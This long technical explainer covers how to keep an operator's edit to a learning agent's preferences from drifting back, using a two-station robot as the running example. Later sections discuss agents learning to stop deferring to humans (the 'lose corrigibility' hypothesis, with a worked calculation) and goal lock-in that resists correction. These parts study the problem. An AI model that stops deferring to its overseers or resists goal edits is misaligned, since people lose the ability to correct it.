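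**The likelihood model matters most when preferences are over hidden states.** The operator should then freeze A once the readings are known to be accurate, or at least compare it regularly with readings taken at known locations. If the preferences are over readings, A can usually keep learning, but someone still needs to check that Y comes from the right place. Freezing the whole model would prevent all these changes, but the robot could no longer learn that a passage had closed or that its motors were wired backwards.

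## Choosing how to protect the edited parameters

An operator can protect edited preferences without freezing the whole model. The seven options below are ordered roughly from lightest to heaviest. No published study appears to have tried any of them on an edited preference, so their guarantees are derived from the update rules, and the robot's figures are calculated. Unless stated otherwise, the edited counts are 10 for X and 90 for Y, the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, and the program doesn't forget.

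Most of the options modify the ordinary counting rule, in which $c_i$ is the preference count for outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the robot has just observed that outcome and 0 if it hasn't:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \eta\, o_i$$

### Write the edit with a large total

The lightest protection keeps this rule and changes only the numbers the operator types. If a share $f$ of later readings are X, the drift formula gives the total $N$ needed to keep the preference within a distance $d$ of its edited value $p^*$ for $n$ readings:

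$$N \ge \eta n\,\frac{|f - p^*| - d}{d}$$

Suppose a fraction $f = 0.7$ of readings will be X, and the operator will accept a rise in the preference for X from 0.1 to 0.15 over the next 10,000 readings. The total count must be at least 110,000, so the operator enters 11,000 for X and 99,000 for the other outcome. An operator who can't estimate $f$ can assume that every reading will be X, which raises the required total to 170,000. The guarantee covers only those 10,000 readings, because a larger total delays reversal but doesn't prevent it.

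Forgetting can defeat this option. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, describe SPM routines for models built from several levels of small discrete models. Learnable priors in these routines usually have a damping setting called the memory scale, $h$. When the program admits every update in full, the rule becomes

$$c_i \leftarrow (c_i + o_i)\,\frac{h}{h+1}$$

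Under this rule, the total count moves towards the memory scale $h$, whatever counts the operator enters. With a memory scale of 100, counts of 10 and 90 lose half their influence after about 70 updates, and counts of 90 and 810 do so after about 230. Without damping, this would take 100 and 900 updates. In a program that uses damping, the operator should therefore raise the memory scale as well as the counts.

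### Reapply the edit on a schedule

The program can also learn as usual and restore the edited counts after every $k$ readings. The preference is furthest from its edited value just before each reset, when the departure is

$$|f - p^*|\,\frac{\eta k}{N + \eta k}$$

When the program resets every 25 readings and 70% of the readings are X, the preference for X peaks at 0.22. If every reading were X, it would peak at 0.28. To guarantee that the preference stays below 0.15, the program would have to reset every 5 readings. This limit holds as long as the resets continue.

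The program should reset the preferences after a set number of readings rather than a set number of hours. If a robot takes one reading a second, it could spend an hour beside the old beacon, and its preference for X would reach 0.98 before an hourly reset. Each reset has to restore the counts as well as C. Because a reset erases the evidence of drift, the program should record the counts just before each one.

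A useful variation restores the edited proportions but keeps the current total. After ten intervals of 25 readings, the total has grown from 100 to 350, so the largest possible rise in the next interval is 0.06 instead of 0.18.

### Pull the counts towards the edited values

A small correction at every update avoids the gaps between resets. After adding the new reading, the program moves each count a fraction $\kappa$ of the way back to its edited value, $c_i^*$:

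$$c_i \leftarrow (1-\kappa)(c_i + \eta\, o_i) + \kappa\, c_i^*$$

This is the rule for decay towards the starting values, with the edited counts as the target instead. New experience can never contribute more than $M = \eta(1-\kappa)/\kappa$ counts, so the preference settles at

$$\frac{N p^* + M f}{N + M}$$

With a pull of 5%, $M$ is 19. If 70% of readings are X, the preference for X settles at about 0.20, and it can't pass 0.25 even if every reading is X. The pull also limits the feedback between preference and behaviour. At a precision of 2 and 30% unavoidable exposure, an unprotected edit fails after about 2,100 readings, but with the pull the preference stays near 0.13.

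The operator has to make sure that the rule pulls the counts towards their edited values. If the program takes its target from an old settings file, the rule will steadily undo the edit.

#### Elastic weight consolidation

Neural networks have a similar problem. When a network learns a new task, it often overwrites the weights it needed for an old one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, addressed this with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the new task's loss, $L_{\text{new}}$ (its measure of error):

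$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight, $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights with a larger $F_i$.

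Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this penalty on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. When they penalized changes to every weight equally, the network remembered the old task better but couldn't learn the new one properly. When they penalized changes to each weight according to its importance to the old task, the network learned both. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games. Without the penalty, an agent never learned to play more than one game, while agents with the penalty learned several.

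The robot's counts already contain something like this stiffness. For two outcomes, the Fisher information is $N/(p(1-p))$, which is about 1,100 for counts of 10 and 90 and ten times that for 100 and 900. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived their penalty by using a bell curve to approximate the probability distribution of the network's weights given the old data. Dirichlet counts store the corresponding information exactly. In that derivation, the new loss grows with the amount of new data while the penalty stays the same, so elastic weight consolidation resembles a large total count more than a permanent pull. If a program averages the new loss over examples, the balance stays constant and the penalty acts more like the permanent pull.

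To protect an edit, the penalty for changing the parameters has to be centered on their edited values, and the operator has to choose how strong it is. If a program calculated each parameter's importance from the robot's experience before the edit, it would protect the old goal.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that the method also underrates a neural network's important weights when the network's predictions are correct and confident. In the common version analysed in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026), an example's influence depends on the square of its error, so an example classified correctly with 99% confidence has about a hundredth of the influence of one at 90%. If an operator trained a new preference into an agent's neural network until the network was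 nearly certain of it, the standard penalty might barely protect that preference. Wiest removes this dependence on error size, which raised accuracy on an image-recognition benchmark by 2.00 percentage points.

### Freeze single entries with a mask

A mask switches off learning for chosen outcomes. The program gives each outcome a value $m_i$, which is 0 if its count is frozen and 1 if it can learn:

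$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + m_i\,\eta\, o_i$$

The frozen counts and the ratios between them stay fixed, but each frozen count's share can still change because it depends on the total of all the counts.

Suppose the robot also takes a neutral reading, Z, in the corridor. The operator freezes the counts for X at 10 and Y at 90, while the count for Z starts near zero and can change with learning.

| | Share of X | Share of Y | Share of Z |
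|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the edit | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| After Z collects 100 counts | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| After Z collects 900 counts | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The robot still prefers Y to X by nine to one, so it behaves as before when it has to choose between the two stations. But if it can also wait in the corridor, then at a precision of 1 it will wait half the time once Z has 100 counts. Each wait adds to Z, the only count that can grow, so the robot gradually stops pursuing the new goal without returning to the old one.

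Freezing the shares instead of the counts solves this. If the frozen shares add up to $S$, the program divides only the remainder among the other outcomes:

$$C_j = (1 - S)\,\frac{c_j}{\sum_{k\ \text{not frozen}} c_k}$$

If the robot also had a reading for its charging bay, the operator could fix X at 0.05 and Y at 0.85 and let the robot learn how to divide the remaining 0.10 between the corridor and the bay, so neither could exceed Y's share. With only one unfrozen outcome, fixing the other shares also fixes that one, so this method is the same as freezing all of C.

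### Freeze all of C

Freezing all of C removes the preference update, so C keeps the operator's values whatever the robot observes and however long it runs. An unmodified pymdp agent already works this way. In SPM, the operator can freeze C by deleting the count field, c, but must also write the edited values into C, because SPM replaces a missing C with flat preferences.

Setting the learning rate to zero may not be enough to protect the edit. It stops new readings from adding to the counts, but forgetting may be a separate step. If that step pulls the counts towards their old starting values, the edit still fades. A complete freeze skips additions, forgetting and floors.

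The operator also has to freeze the right array. Zaghw and colleagues distinguish the agent's fixed preferences, which score its plans, from a learnable prior over outcomes, which they also label c. Freezing that prior would not protect the preferences. In a model with several levels, a higher level may set the preferences of the level below, so the operator may have to freeze both.

Even a complete freeze protects only C, so habits and learned beliefs about routes still need their own treatment.

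### Learn only from evidence the operator controls

A robot may need to learn preferences that nobody can easily write down as numbers. The program can then keep learning but count only evidence that the operator has approved. In the rule below, $g$ is 1 for approved evidence and 0 for everything else:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + g\,\eta\, o_i$$

In the long run, the preference for X approaches the share of X in the approved evidence, regardless of what the robot reads in service.

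Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) used this separation in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, where the agents' preferences come from a neural network. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs to learn what an expert would expect to see next. They then held the network fixed while the agent learned how its environment worked and how to score its actions. They contrast this with Sajid and colleagues' method, in which an agent learns preferences from its own interaction with the environment.

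Learning what should come next helps when the way to a goal is indirect. In MountainCar, a standard test, a car has to move away from its goal before reaching it. Shin and colleagues report that agents learned little in this test with a hand-set preference for the final position and did better with preferences learned from experts. Their agents did about as well in MountainCar as behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's actions directly, but cloning was better at balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple environments and that learning was unstable.

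They did not edit any preferences. Changing such an agent's goal would require retraining the preference network on new demonstrations, since there is no single number to overwrite. The demonstrations would have to cover the situations the agent might meet, because the preferred next observation depends on the current one.

Later work shows how this protection can be incomplete. *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes robots given five demonstration episodes per task. Their preference model learns only from successful runs, using a mask that is 1 for states in those runs and 0 for all others. On 32 simulated tasks, the agent's average success rate matched or exceeded that of every method it was compared with. On a real robot arm, it picked up blocks in 89% of attempts, compared with 81% for the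 next best method.

However, the successful runs can include the agent's own. If an operator changes the goal but not the test for success, the agent's trips to the old goal still pass the mask. Suppose the two-station robot receives 20 demonstrations of Y, which takes its counts to 10 for X and 110 for Y. If the robot then adds ten "successful" trips to X each week, the counts are equal after ten weeks. To prevent this, the operator has to exclude the robot's own runs or update the definition of success along with the goal.

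A formula could also determine how much of the evidence to admit. The routines that Zaghw and colleagues describe include a gate for updates to the likelihood model, which admits more of an update if it makes the model more informative or brings the model's expected outcomes closer to the agent's fixed preferences. They don't apply the gate to preference counts. A program could do so using only the preference part of the formula, with the operator's values of 0.1 and 0.9 as the fixed preferences. The protection would then depend on the gate's precision, which sets how sharply it distinguishes between updates. At a precision of 1, the gate would admit about half of every reading, whether X or Y, and so give almost no protection. At 100, it would initially admit about 12% of each X and 55% of each Y.

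### Keep a fixed preference beside a learned one

The last option stores two preference distributions. The operator sets one, which learning never changes, and the agent learns the other as usual. The program combines them whenever it scores a plan, and the rule for combining them determines what the operator's distribution can guarantee.

A weighted average gives the operator's distribution a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

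$$C = \rho\, C_{\text{operator}} + (1-\rho)\, C_{\text{learned}}$$

If the operator's preferences are 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y and $\rho$ is 0.8, the combined preference for X can't exceed 0.28, even if the learned preference for X reaches 1. Y always stays ahead of X if $\rho$ is above 0.56. The operator can therefore choose how much influence experience has and know the worst result in advance.

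Multiplying the distributions and rescaling the result to sum to one gives no such limit:

$$C \propto C_{\text{operator}} \times C_{\text{learned}}$$

If the learned preference for X is 0.9, it cancels the operator's preference for Y, leaving the robot indifferent. If it rises to 0.99, the combined preference for X is 0.92. Zaghw and colleagues describe this kind of multiplication for priors that a higher level of a model passes to a lower one, where the aim is to provide context without overriding the lower level.

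Multiplication is better for preferences against an outcome. Suppose the operator gives a flat battery a preference of 0.001, but the robot has often run flat and its learned preference is 0.9. With one alternative outcome, multiplication gives a combined preference of about 0.01, while the weighted average gives 0.18. Capping the learned distribution would also limit how far experience could shift the result under multiplication. If experience could favour X over Y by at most 3 to 1, an operator's preference of 9 to 1 for Y would still leave Y ahead by 3 to 1.

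### Old numbers that a freeze doesn't reach

A freeze stops the learning routine from changing the preferences, but other parts of the program may still hold the old values.

Forgetting rules, floors and memory windows may all refer to stored starting counts. The operator should change these to the edited values, so that a rule that decays preferences towards the starting counts pulls them towards the edit.

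The setup script in pymdp's *Quickstart (JAX)* supplies the agent's preferences (C) when it builds the agent, so running it again overwrites any later edit to them. The example uses flat preferences, so a restart would leave the robot with no goal. If a script contained the old preferences, rerunning it would restore the old goal immediately.

Restoring a backup made before the edit brings back the old preferences (C). A program built on pymdp can also bring them back while it is running, if it starts a learning update from the unedited agent and overwrites the edited agent with the result. This can happen even if learning never changed C.

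**Scheduled resets.** Some programs return preferences to neutral values or discard old counts at fixed intervals. Sajid and colleagues discarded old counts in the version of Pepper with a five-episode memory. If an operator stopped new readings from adding to the counts but left this deletion running, the program would eventually delete the edited counts without replacing them.

A simple safeguard is to keep the edited values in a separate record that the learning program can't write to. The program can compare C and its counts with this record whenever it starts, loads a copy or resets, and stop if the difference is larger than the operator allows.

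### Matching the protection to the cause

The table lists the lightest protection that stops each cause of drift or keeps it within a limit the operator has chosen.

| Cause | Lightest protection | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the old outcome over a known period | Large total | No forgetting |
| Readings of the old outcome with no end date | Reapply the edit on a schedule | The schedule counts readings |
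| Bursts of old readings that a schedule could miss | Pull towards the edited counts | The target is the edit |
| Forgetting that weakens a large total | Pull towards the edited counts | It replaces the old forgetting rule |
| Decay towards old starting values, or a floor at them | Change the stored starting values | The change covers every count |
| A neutral or new outcome that gathers counts | Freeze the shares of the protected outcomes | The mask applies to shares, not counts |
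| Any change in C is unacceptable | Freeze all of C | The freeze covers forgetting and floors |
| The robot's own runs teach it the old goal | Learn only from approved evidence | The test for success matches the new goal |
| The robot must keep learning preferences, but Y must stay ahead of X | Weighted average of fixed and learned preferences | The operator's weight is above 0.56 in the robot's case |
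| A restart, saved copy or scheduled reset | Update every stored copy and setup script | The program checks C after loading |
| Habits or learned beliefs about routes | Reset the habits or retrain the routes | Protecting C has no effect on these |
| A preferred state comes to mean something else | Freeze or recalibrate the likelihood model | The readings are accurate |

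## What freezing and protection cost

Every protection in the table above limits how far experience can change the preferences, including experience the operator would have wanted the robot to learn from. How serious a drawback this is depends on how often the goal changes, whether the edit was right, and who can change the preference values later.

### Slower relearning

The drift formula is the same whether or not the operator wants the drift. Suppose the users come to want the robot back at the left station, and 70% of its readings are now X. With counts of 10 and 90, its preference for X reaches 0.5 after 200 readings. With counts of 11,000 and 99,000, which were needed earlier to protect an edit for 10,000 readings, this takes 220,000 readings, or about five months at one reading a minute, and a frozen preference never reaches 0.5.

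This is a case of the stability–plasticity dilemma, which *Counter-Inferential Behavior in Natural and Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2025) describes as a balance between taking in new data and keeping old knowledge. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) notes that accumulating Dirichlet counts shift this balance towards stability unless the program includes something like forgetting.

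The published measurements concern beliefs about the world, but the counts behind those beliefs accumulate in the same way as the counts behind learned preferences. Friston and colleagues ran their maze agent for 64 trials with habits switched off. The reward was in the left arm for the first 32 trials and in the right arm after that. By about trial 16, the agent had stopped checking the cue and was going straight to the reward. After the reward moved, the agent went to the wrong arm four times before it started checking the cue again. They attribute this delay entirely to the beliefs the agent had built up about where the reward would be.

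Forgetting shortens such delays, but the best rate depends on how often the world changes. In *Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility*, Sales and colleagues (2019) gave agents a choice of three arms, one that gave a reward 90% of the time and two that did so 10% of the time. When the best arm changed every 15 trials, an agent that forgot quickly collected more reward than one that forgot slowly. The slower agent did better when the best arm changed every 50 trials. A third agent forgot faster whenever it had to revise its beliefs sharply. It did at least as well as the others on both schedules, and better than either when the best arm changed at random intervals.

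This kind of forgetting suits the robot's likelihood and transition models better than its preferences, because a surprising reading is evidence that a belief about the building is out of date but isn't evidence of whether the operator still wants Y.

Fixed preferences can also reduce performance when an agent's needs change from moment to moment. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, an agent on a small grid has to eat, drink and breathe, and drinking uses up its oxygen. Some agents had fixed preferences for food and water, while others recalculated them at every step from their estimated hunger and thirst. On the original 11 layouts, agents with fixed preferences survived 56% of each episode and agents that only recalculated them survived 67%, but this difference could be due to chance. Across 72 further layouts, recalculating raised survival by 8 percentage points on average,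 though it didn't help on the 24 layouts chosen as the hardest.

An operator who froze the numbers in C would lose that benefit. But the designers had written the recalculation rule, and the agents couldn't change it. In an agent like this, the operator could protect the rule and let the numbers vary.

### When the goal is out of reach

If the right station closes for good, a frozen preference for Y does not change. The robot still acts, because it compares its plans' scores and a penalty shared by all of them cancels out. Its behaviour then depends on how it ranks the other outcomes.

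Suppose the operator froze the preferences at 0.90 for Y, 0.09 for X and 0.01 for Z, the neutral reading in the corridor. Once the robot has learned that it can't reach Y, it can go left, which scores 2.41, or wait in the corridor, which scores 4.61. Lower scores are better, so at a precision of 1 it goes left nine times in ten, and the old behaviour returns even though C hasn't changed. If the operator had given X 0.01 and Z 0.09, the robot would wait nine times in ten instead. Before freezing C, an operator should therefore decide what the robot ought to do when it can't reach its goal, and rank the remaining outcomes to match.

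*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), which models how an observer predicts what others will reach for, similarly assumes that its simulated agents exclude any object they can't reach and rescale their preferences among the rest. With reliable trips and a precision of 1, the robot chooses in the same proportions. However, it has to find out what is out of reach, which the simulated agents already know.

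The robot may need many failed trips to learn that a station has closed. Suppose it has recorded 20 successful trips to the station on the right and no failures, and each failed trip now leaves it in the corridor. If the robot judges plans by its preferences alone, going left becomes the better plan after 21 failures. If it also values finding out where an uncertain trip will leave it, the change takes 38 failures. With a frozen transition model, the robot keeps setting off for the closed station nine times in ten, however many trips fail.

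### What different fixed goals do to knowledge

The most detailed study of how fixed preferences affect learning is by Torresan and colleagues, who compared four kinds of preference distribution. A "hard" goal put nearly all the probability on one square of a grid, while a "soft" goal spread it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had "goal shaping", a separate target for each time step along a route to the final square. The others had the same target at every step.

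The grid was three by three, with no obstacles. Agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn what their moves did. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five steps. Each agent considered 256 plans of four moves, only six of which reached the goal.

| Preferences | How often agents reached the goal |
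|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, without goal shaping | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, without goal shaping | A smaller drop, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |

Without shaping, agents with soft goals spent 15% of their time on the goal square and agents with hard goals spent 14.2%. These figures differ from success rates because an agent needed four moves to reach the square, so even one that succeeded every time would have been there for one step in five, or 20%.

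The drop around episode 50 came from how the agents scored unfamiliar plans. Their score included "risk", the divergence between the states they expected a plan to reach and the states they preferred. When an agent had rarely tried a plan, its prediction was vague, and a vague prediction diverges less from sharp preferences than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

For example, suppose a hard goal gives the final square a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar plan that succeeds spends three steps on other squares, at a risk of 4.61 each, and ends with a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. A plan with completely unknown results has a risk of 1.91 per step, or 7.6 over four steps, so it scores better than the plan that works. The agents still succeeded fairly often because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that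 included that move at that step. Trying the unfamiliar plans also taught them where those plans led.

The agents with soft goals and shaping come closest to having a preference they could never satisfy. Their preferences covered several squares at each step, but every move led to exactly one square, so no plan could match those preferences. The risk of every plan settled between 2 and 4, with no clear difference between plans that reached the goal and plans that didn't.

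Goal shaping gave the best performance, but the agents learned less about the grid. Shaped agents settled on one route, while agents without shaping eventually found all six and learned transition models closer to the true ones. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this.

The study kept all four kinds of preference fixed instead of letting agents learn them, so it doesn't measure what an agent loses when an operator freezes C. It is more useful for deciding what to freeze. If the operator freezes a series of stops leading to the right station, the robot will probably learn the trip quickly but know little about other routes when the next edit comes. The robot will make more mistakes if only the destination is frozen, but it will learn more of the building.

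Changeable preferences don't guarantee broader knowledge either. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, agents that recalculated their preferences experienced a narrower range of hunger, thirst and oxygen levels than agents with fixed preferences. They learned slightly more about the levels they experienced and less about the full range.

Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022) explain in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* that how much an agent explores depends on how precise its preferences are. Setting the robot's preference for Y to 0.999 instead of 0.9 raises its advantage over X from 2.2 nats to 6.9, which would outweigh most of the information bonuses calculated earlier. An operator who wants a lasting edit can freeze a moderate preference instead of making it extreme.

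### When the edit itself is wrong

A freeze protects a mistaken edit as well as a correct one. Suppose the operator misread a floor plan and made the robot prefer the right-hand station, where it should never go. According to Wilson and colleagues, when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause lies in its beliefs, preferences or model assumptions, because the decision rule stays the same. The robot will therefore pursue that station as competently as it would have pursued the correct one.

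Leaving preference learning on is unlikely to fix this, because a robot that prefers Y mostly observes Y, which strengthens the mistaken preference.

How serious the mistake is depends on how the operator can correct it. An operator who can still write to the robot's memory can overwrite the numbers again. The size of the old counts doesn't matter, because the new ones replace them. The operator still has to deal with whatever the robot did before someone noticed, and update any stored targets and backups.

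An operator who has lost that access has to correct the robot through evidence. With counts of 10 and 90, it takes 80 demonstrations of X to make the two preferences equal, or nearly seven hours at five minutes each. With counts of 11,000 and 99,000, it takes 88,000 demonstrations, or about ten months without a break. If C is frozen, demonstrations cannot change the preferences at all.

The same concern arises with much more capable systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses guarantees about how successive generations of AI systems will behave, warns that a method for locking in good principles could also lock in "poorly chosen or malicious" ones. It adds that many people think reducing the risk of accidents requires being able to modify an AI system's goals.

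An operator can stop C from changing with experience and still be able to edit it. For this robot, it is enough to keep a way of writing to C and test it before relying on the freeze. A more capable agent might resist another edit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify a goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept later updates. The method applies to any goal and doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

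### Freezing the world model as well

Freezing A and B stops learned beliefs from bringing back the old behaviour, but the robot's world model then goes out of date.

Prakki's research agent relearned without anyone intervening when its results changed, which it couldn't have done with a frozen likelihood model. The agent learned how well four research methods worked in each of 16 industries. After ten trials, Prakki changed the results for one industry. The agent's score for that industry fell steeply and then rose steadily over the next 20 trials, though it didn't regain its earlier peak. In another test, Prakki changed the results for many industries, and the agent's total score passed its previous best by the 18th trial. Prakki acknowledges that growing confidence about the unchanged industries may have inflated that total.

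Freezing habits (E) has a smaller downside. In Friston and colleagues' simulations, the agent made decisions faster as its habit formed. A robot that can't form habits has to keep using slower planning for trips it makes every day. If planning is quick enough, the operator may lose very little.

### Agents that learn when to stop asking

Learning may eventually make an agent stop asking a person what to do. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied this possibility in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, using an extension of the off-switch game, in which an agent can act, switch itself off or let a person decide.

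In their version of the game, two agents can each take one of two actions or ask a human to choose between them. The agents don't know which of two sets of payoffs applies, and they have a belief about how often the human chooses well. In an equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The researchers call the game corrigible if it has only one equilibrium, in which both agents ask the human.

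They calculated which beliefs lead agents to ask a human. In a version where one agent defends against an adversary, the defender gains by asking a perfectly reliable human whenever it is uncertain which action is better, but gains nothing by asking one who chooses at random. The results were less intuitive with two agents whose interests might conflict, where an agent sometimes became more willing to ask as the human became less reliable.

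In those calculations the agents' beliefs don't change. In an appendix on further work, Dable-Heath and colleagues consider agents that use Dirichlet counts to learn from the human's choices. They hypothesize that such agents will learn what the human wants and "eventually lose corrigibility". They describe this as the behaviour observed when the human is imperfect, but they report no experiment.

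A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an agent has no idea which of two actions a person prefers, but knows that the person picks the right one nine times in ten. After one answer, the agent is 90% sure, so asking again is no better than acting on what it knows. If it asks anyway and gets the same answer, it is 98.8% sure, assuming the person's errors are independent. Acting alone is then better than following a third answer.

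Dable-Heath and colleagues say that designers could easily avoid drift by fixing the agents' parameters, but that this would lose much of the value of learning. They compare a machine that makes good enough coffee for everyone with one that learns to make the best coffee for its owner. They suggest limiting how far the agents can move from their initial settings, much as a pull towards the edited counts limits drift.

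*The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that an agent has less reason to defer if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. But it cites work showing that complete obedience has a drawback too, because an agent with a good model of what a fallible person wants can serve that person better than one that follows every instruction literally. The two-station robot never asks for permission, so it can't lose deference in this way, but a designer who added a permission step would have to consider the problem.

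### Who should change the preferences

Some researchers see learnable preferences as part of the purpose of active inference. Sajid and colleagues describe an agent's ultimate goal as keeping a coherent character and persisting over time, and they see learning its own preferences as a natural way to do that. On this view, freezing C prevents the agent from doing something it is supposed to do for itself.

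Research on AI assistants offers a different reason to let an agent's preferences change, which is that people's preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system aligned to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term values. In simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), tying a system more closely to people's past preferences made the population worse off, although updating its model of their preferences more quickly could offset part of the loss.

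People who want to control the agent from outside worry about who chooses its goals. Pepper's designers advised against using it where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour. A fixed C that only the operator can change also makes clear who is responsible for the goal.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the agent learns from. Changes in what people want are a good reason to update C, but the counting rule updates it only from what the robot observes. Learnable preferences make most sense when the evidence comes from people, as with demonstrations, or when nobody has a particular goal in mind, and least sense just after an operator has corrected the goal.

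### The price of each protection for the robot

The table covers the case where the edit to 10 and 90 was a mistake and every later reading is X. For each protection, it shows how far experience alone could correct the robot and what the operator would have to change to correct it directly.

| Protection | Highest preference for X | Readings until X draws level with Y | To make a new edit, change |
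|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches 1 | 80 | The counts |
| Large total of 110,000 | Approaches 1 | 88,000 | The counts |
| Reset every 25 readings | 0.28 | Never | The counts and the stored copy |
| Pull of 5% towards the edit | 0.24 | Never | The counts and the target |
| Frozen shares for X and Y | As set | Never | The shares |
| All of C frozen | 0.10 | Never | C |
| Approved evidence only | Approaches 1 | 80 approved readings | The counts |
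| Fixed preference with 80% of the weight | 0.28 | Never | The fixed preference |

For this robot, freezing all of C is the best tradeoff as long as the operator can still edit C. The operator can state the goal in two numbers, so the robot doesn't need to learn it from experience. The drawback is that the operator has to make a new edit each time the goal changes.

A large total is a worse trade-off, because it makes wanted relearning 1,100 times slower without making the edit permanent. Resets and a pull towards the edit prevent nearly as much adaptation as a freeze but still allow some drift, so they are worth using only if short-term changes in preference are useful.

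Freezing only the shares for X and Y is worthwhile if the robot has other outcomes to learn about, such as where to wait between trips. Combining a fixed preference with a learned one also leaves the robot some room to learn from experience, but the operator has to accept the worst case of 0.28. Approving evidence takes the most staff time and is hard to justify for a goal that someone could type in.

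Freezing A and B means someone has to update the robot's model whenever a door closes or a technician replaces a sensor.

If the operator will lose write access once the robot is delivered, freezing C is the riskiest choice in the table. The operator should then use approved evidence with a modest total, so that a few hours of demonstrations can still correct a mistake.

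## Testing whether an edit has held

An edit that works on its first day may not last, because the agent has learned very little since the edit was made. To test whether it lasts, an operator needs a record from before the edit, measurements taken while the agent learns, and a way to find the cause if the old behaviour returns. There seems to be no published test for this, so the procedure below follows from the update rules and borrows from tests of other systems.

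### Before the edit

The operator should save the whole agent, not just C. That includes every set of counts, the stored starting counts, the precision, and the learning and forgetting settings. The operator should also save a second copy just after the edit, as the starting point for finding causes.

Next, the operator runs the agent through a fixed set of tasks with learning switched off, so that the test adds nothing to the counts. For the robot, these could include starting midway between the stations, starting at each station, starting without knowing where it is, and starting with the passage to the right closed. The operator repeats the same tasks just after the edit and at every later check, resetting the robot's beliefs about its location each time.

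If the program can print the probability of each plan, those probabilities are better evidence than the robot's choices. At a precision of 2, a robot with a preference of 0.1 for X goes left in 1.2% of trials, and one with a preference of 0.2 does so in 5.9%. Over 50 trials, that is an average of 0.6 trips left against 2.9, a difference that chance could easily hide in the choices but that is immediately visible in the plan probabilities.

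### What to log afterwards

After each learning update, the program should log the preference counts, C itself and the share of each outcome among the readings since the edit. It should also log the counts for A, B and E, and the robot's true location from an outside source such as a camera. The outside source matters because a robot that is wrong about where it went records the mistake as experience. Each update to the B counts adds the agent's joint belief that it was in one state and then in another, as *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out.

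The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current preferences are from the edited ones:

$$D_{KL}(C_{\text{now}}\,\|\,C_{\text{edit}}) = \sum_i C_{\text{now}}(i)\,\ln\frac{C_{\text{now}}(i)}{C_{\text{edit}}(i)}$$

The distance between the agent's current preferences and the edited ones is zero when the two match and grows as they separate. It doesn't show whether the preferences are moving back toward the old ones, so the operator should also measure their distance from the old preferences.

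| Current preference for X | Distance from the edit (X = 0.1) | Distance from the old preferences (X = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 1.99 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 0.15 | 0.012 | 1.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.044 | 1.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 0 |

When preferences drift back, the distance from the edit grows and the distance from the old preferences shrinks. If both grow, the preferences are moving toward some third set, perhaps because counts are accumulating for a neutral reading. With only two outcomes, the preference for X is simpler to track and gives the same information, but the distances are useful when C has dozens of entries. The distance from the edit is infinite if the edit assigned exactly zero to an outcome that now has some preference, so a small positive number is a safer entry.

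### How long to watch the robot

Suppose the robot has a precision of 2, a learning rate of 1 and no forgetting, and that 30% of its readings are X regardless of what it chooses. The drift formula, combined with the feedback between choices and readings, predicts the path below.

| Preference for X | Share of its chosen trips that go left | Readings needed from counts of 10 and 90 | Readings needed from counts of 1,000 and 9,000 |
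|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 0.20 | 6% | 80 | 8,000 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 165 | 16,500 |
| 0.30 | 16% | 310 | 31,000 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 2,100 | 210,000 |

The threshold for action depends on what behaviour the operator can tolerate. If at most one in ten chosen trips can go to the left station, the preference for X must stay below 0.25. With the smaller counts, acting at 0.20 leaves about 85 readings to make a correction. An individual robot's preference would typically be within about 0.02 of the predicted value at that point, so some robots will cross the threshold noticeably earlier than others.

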